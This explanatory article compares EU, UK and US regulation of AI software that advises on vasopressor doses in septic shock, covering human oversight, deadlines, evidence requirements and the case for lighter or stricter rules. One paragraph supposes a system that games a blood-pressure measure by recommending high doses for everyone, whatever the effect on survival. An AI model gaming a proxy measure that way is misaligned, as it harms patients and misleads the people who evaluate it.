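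The AI Act also treats AI that is itself a medical device as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, which covers vasopressor advice in either class IIb or class III. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, follow the instructions for use, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

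Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not set a minimum share of bad advice that the people overseeing a system must catch. In a simulated ward, doctors let through 17% of the unsafe doses even without time pressure. A developer could probably meet much of the requirement with a good display and an override button, so a hospital should also ask for test results showing how often people catch the system's bad advice.

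These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as triaging emergency patients. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, including medical devices, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then will generally come under the duties only if their design changes significantly. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime.

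The rules could change again. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws, so that most of the Act's high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. Supporters want to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. Critics worry that the Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent to some of the Act's requirements, such as those on human oversight.

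### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still regulates devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU law. Under these rules, some decision support software falls into class I, the lowest, and the manufacturer can declare for itself that the product complies. The same vasopressor software could therefore need review by a notified body in France but no equivalent check in England. In 2022 the government said it would move more software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

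The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which enforces the rules, also accepts many devices that carry the EU's CE mark. A hospital can therefore ask whether the product has a certificate under the current EU Regulation, and in which class.

A developer that wants to test an unmarked device on patients must normally notify the MHRA 60 days in advance and obtain ethical approval. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties after sale, including active monitoring and deadlines similar to the EU's for reporting serious incidents.

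In England, NHS standards require both the manufacturer of a health IT system and the hospital that introduces it to assess its clinical risks and document how they will control them. The hospital must put a qualified clinician in charge of this work. For a system that gives unconventional advice, the recorded hazards should include doctors accepting a harmful dose and doctors rejecting a beneficial one.

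The UK has no general law equivalent to the AI Act. The MHRA runs a programme called the AI Airlock, in which developers and regulators work through problems with new products. In 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

### What each regime asks about patient outcomes

| Route | Main clinical evidence | Must the developer show better survival? |
|---|---|---|
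| US, 510(k) clearance | Equivalence to a product already on sale, sometimes with clinical data | No |
| US, De Novo for a fluid recommender | How advice and treatment relate to the body's response | No |
| US, premarket approval | Clinically significant results, usually from studies in patients | Not always |
| EU, class III | A clinical benefit, normally with a study in patients | No, other benefits can count |
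| Great Britain, class I | A clinical evaluation that the manufacturer checks itself | No |

The EU comes closest to requiring evidence about patient outcomes in every case, because it defines clinical benefit as a measurable effect that matters to patients. But the definition also includes a positive effect on how clinicians manage patients, so even a class III product could reach the market without evidence that it saves lives.

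If FDA judged vasopressor advice by the same kind of measure as fluid advice, a developer might need to show only that blood pressure usually reached 65 mmHg after doctors followed it. As with a training reward based on blood pressure, a system could do well on that test by recommending high doses for everyone, whether or not more patients survived.

### Should the rules be lighter or stricter?

The main argument for lighter rules is that delays can lead to deaths. If software lowered mortality in septic shock from 40% to 39%, and 10,000 patients a year would be treated with its help, a two-year delay would result in 200 more deaths. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warns in its response to the discussion paper, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), that a poorly designed framework could delay patients' access and discourage investment.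 It adds that the rules could be too strict or too lenient.

If the software instead raises mortality to 41%, releasing it two years early causes 200 more deaths. Nobody yet knows whether vasopressor software is more likely to lower mortality or raise it, so a delay is worthwhile only if the developer uses the time to find out rather than to do paperwork.

Lighter rules are easier to justify for hospitals that build their own systems. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues that these systems should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Such a hospital can adapt the software to its own patients and withdraw it quickly. But it may be reluctant to find fault with its own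 system, so someone outside the hospital should review the results.

Strict rules can also push developers towards designs that fall outside them. A company might rank several doses with its preferred one first, or sell a general chatbot and leave doctors to ask it about doses. Patients would be no safer, and the regulator would see less of the evidence.

One argument for stricter rules is that the current ones depend heavily on the clinician. FDA tries to control over-reliance partly through labels and usability tests, and Article 14 depends on a well-informed person catching mistakes. The experiments on automation bias give little reason to expect this when the bad advice looks plausible. Critical care also has a history of treatments that seemed promising until a randomised trial tested them, as early vasopressin did before VASSPR.

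FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for close monitoring afterwards, according to Covington. FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments, with competing views on the best approach, RAPS's *GenAI* reports. For unconventional treatment advice, accepting more uncertainty would be reasonable only if the monitoring included a randomised comparison. A regulator could let a limited number of hospitals use the software, require them to introduce it in random order, and end the authorisation if survival did not improve by an agreed date. Patients would get earlier access to a system that might help them, and the developer would have to produce evidence that none of the current routes reliably requires.
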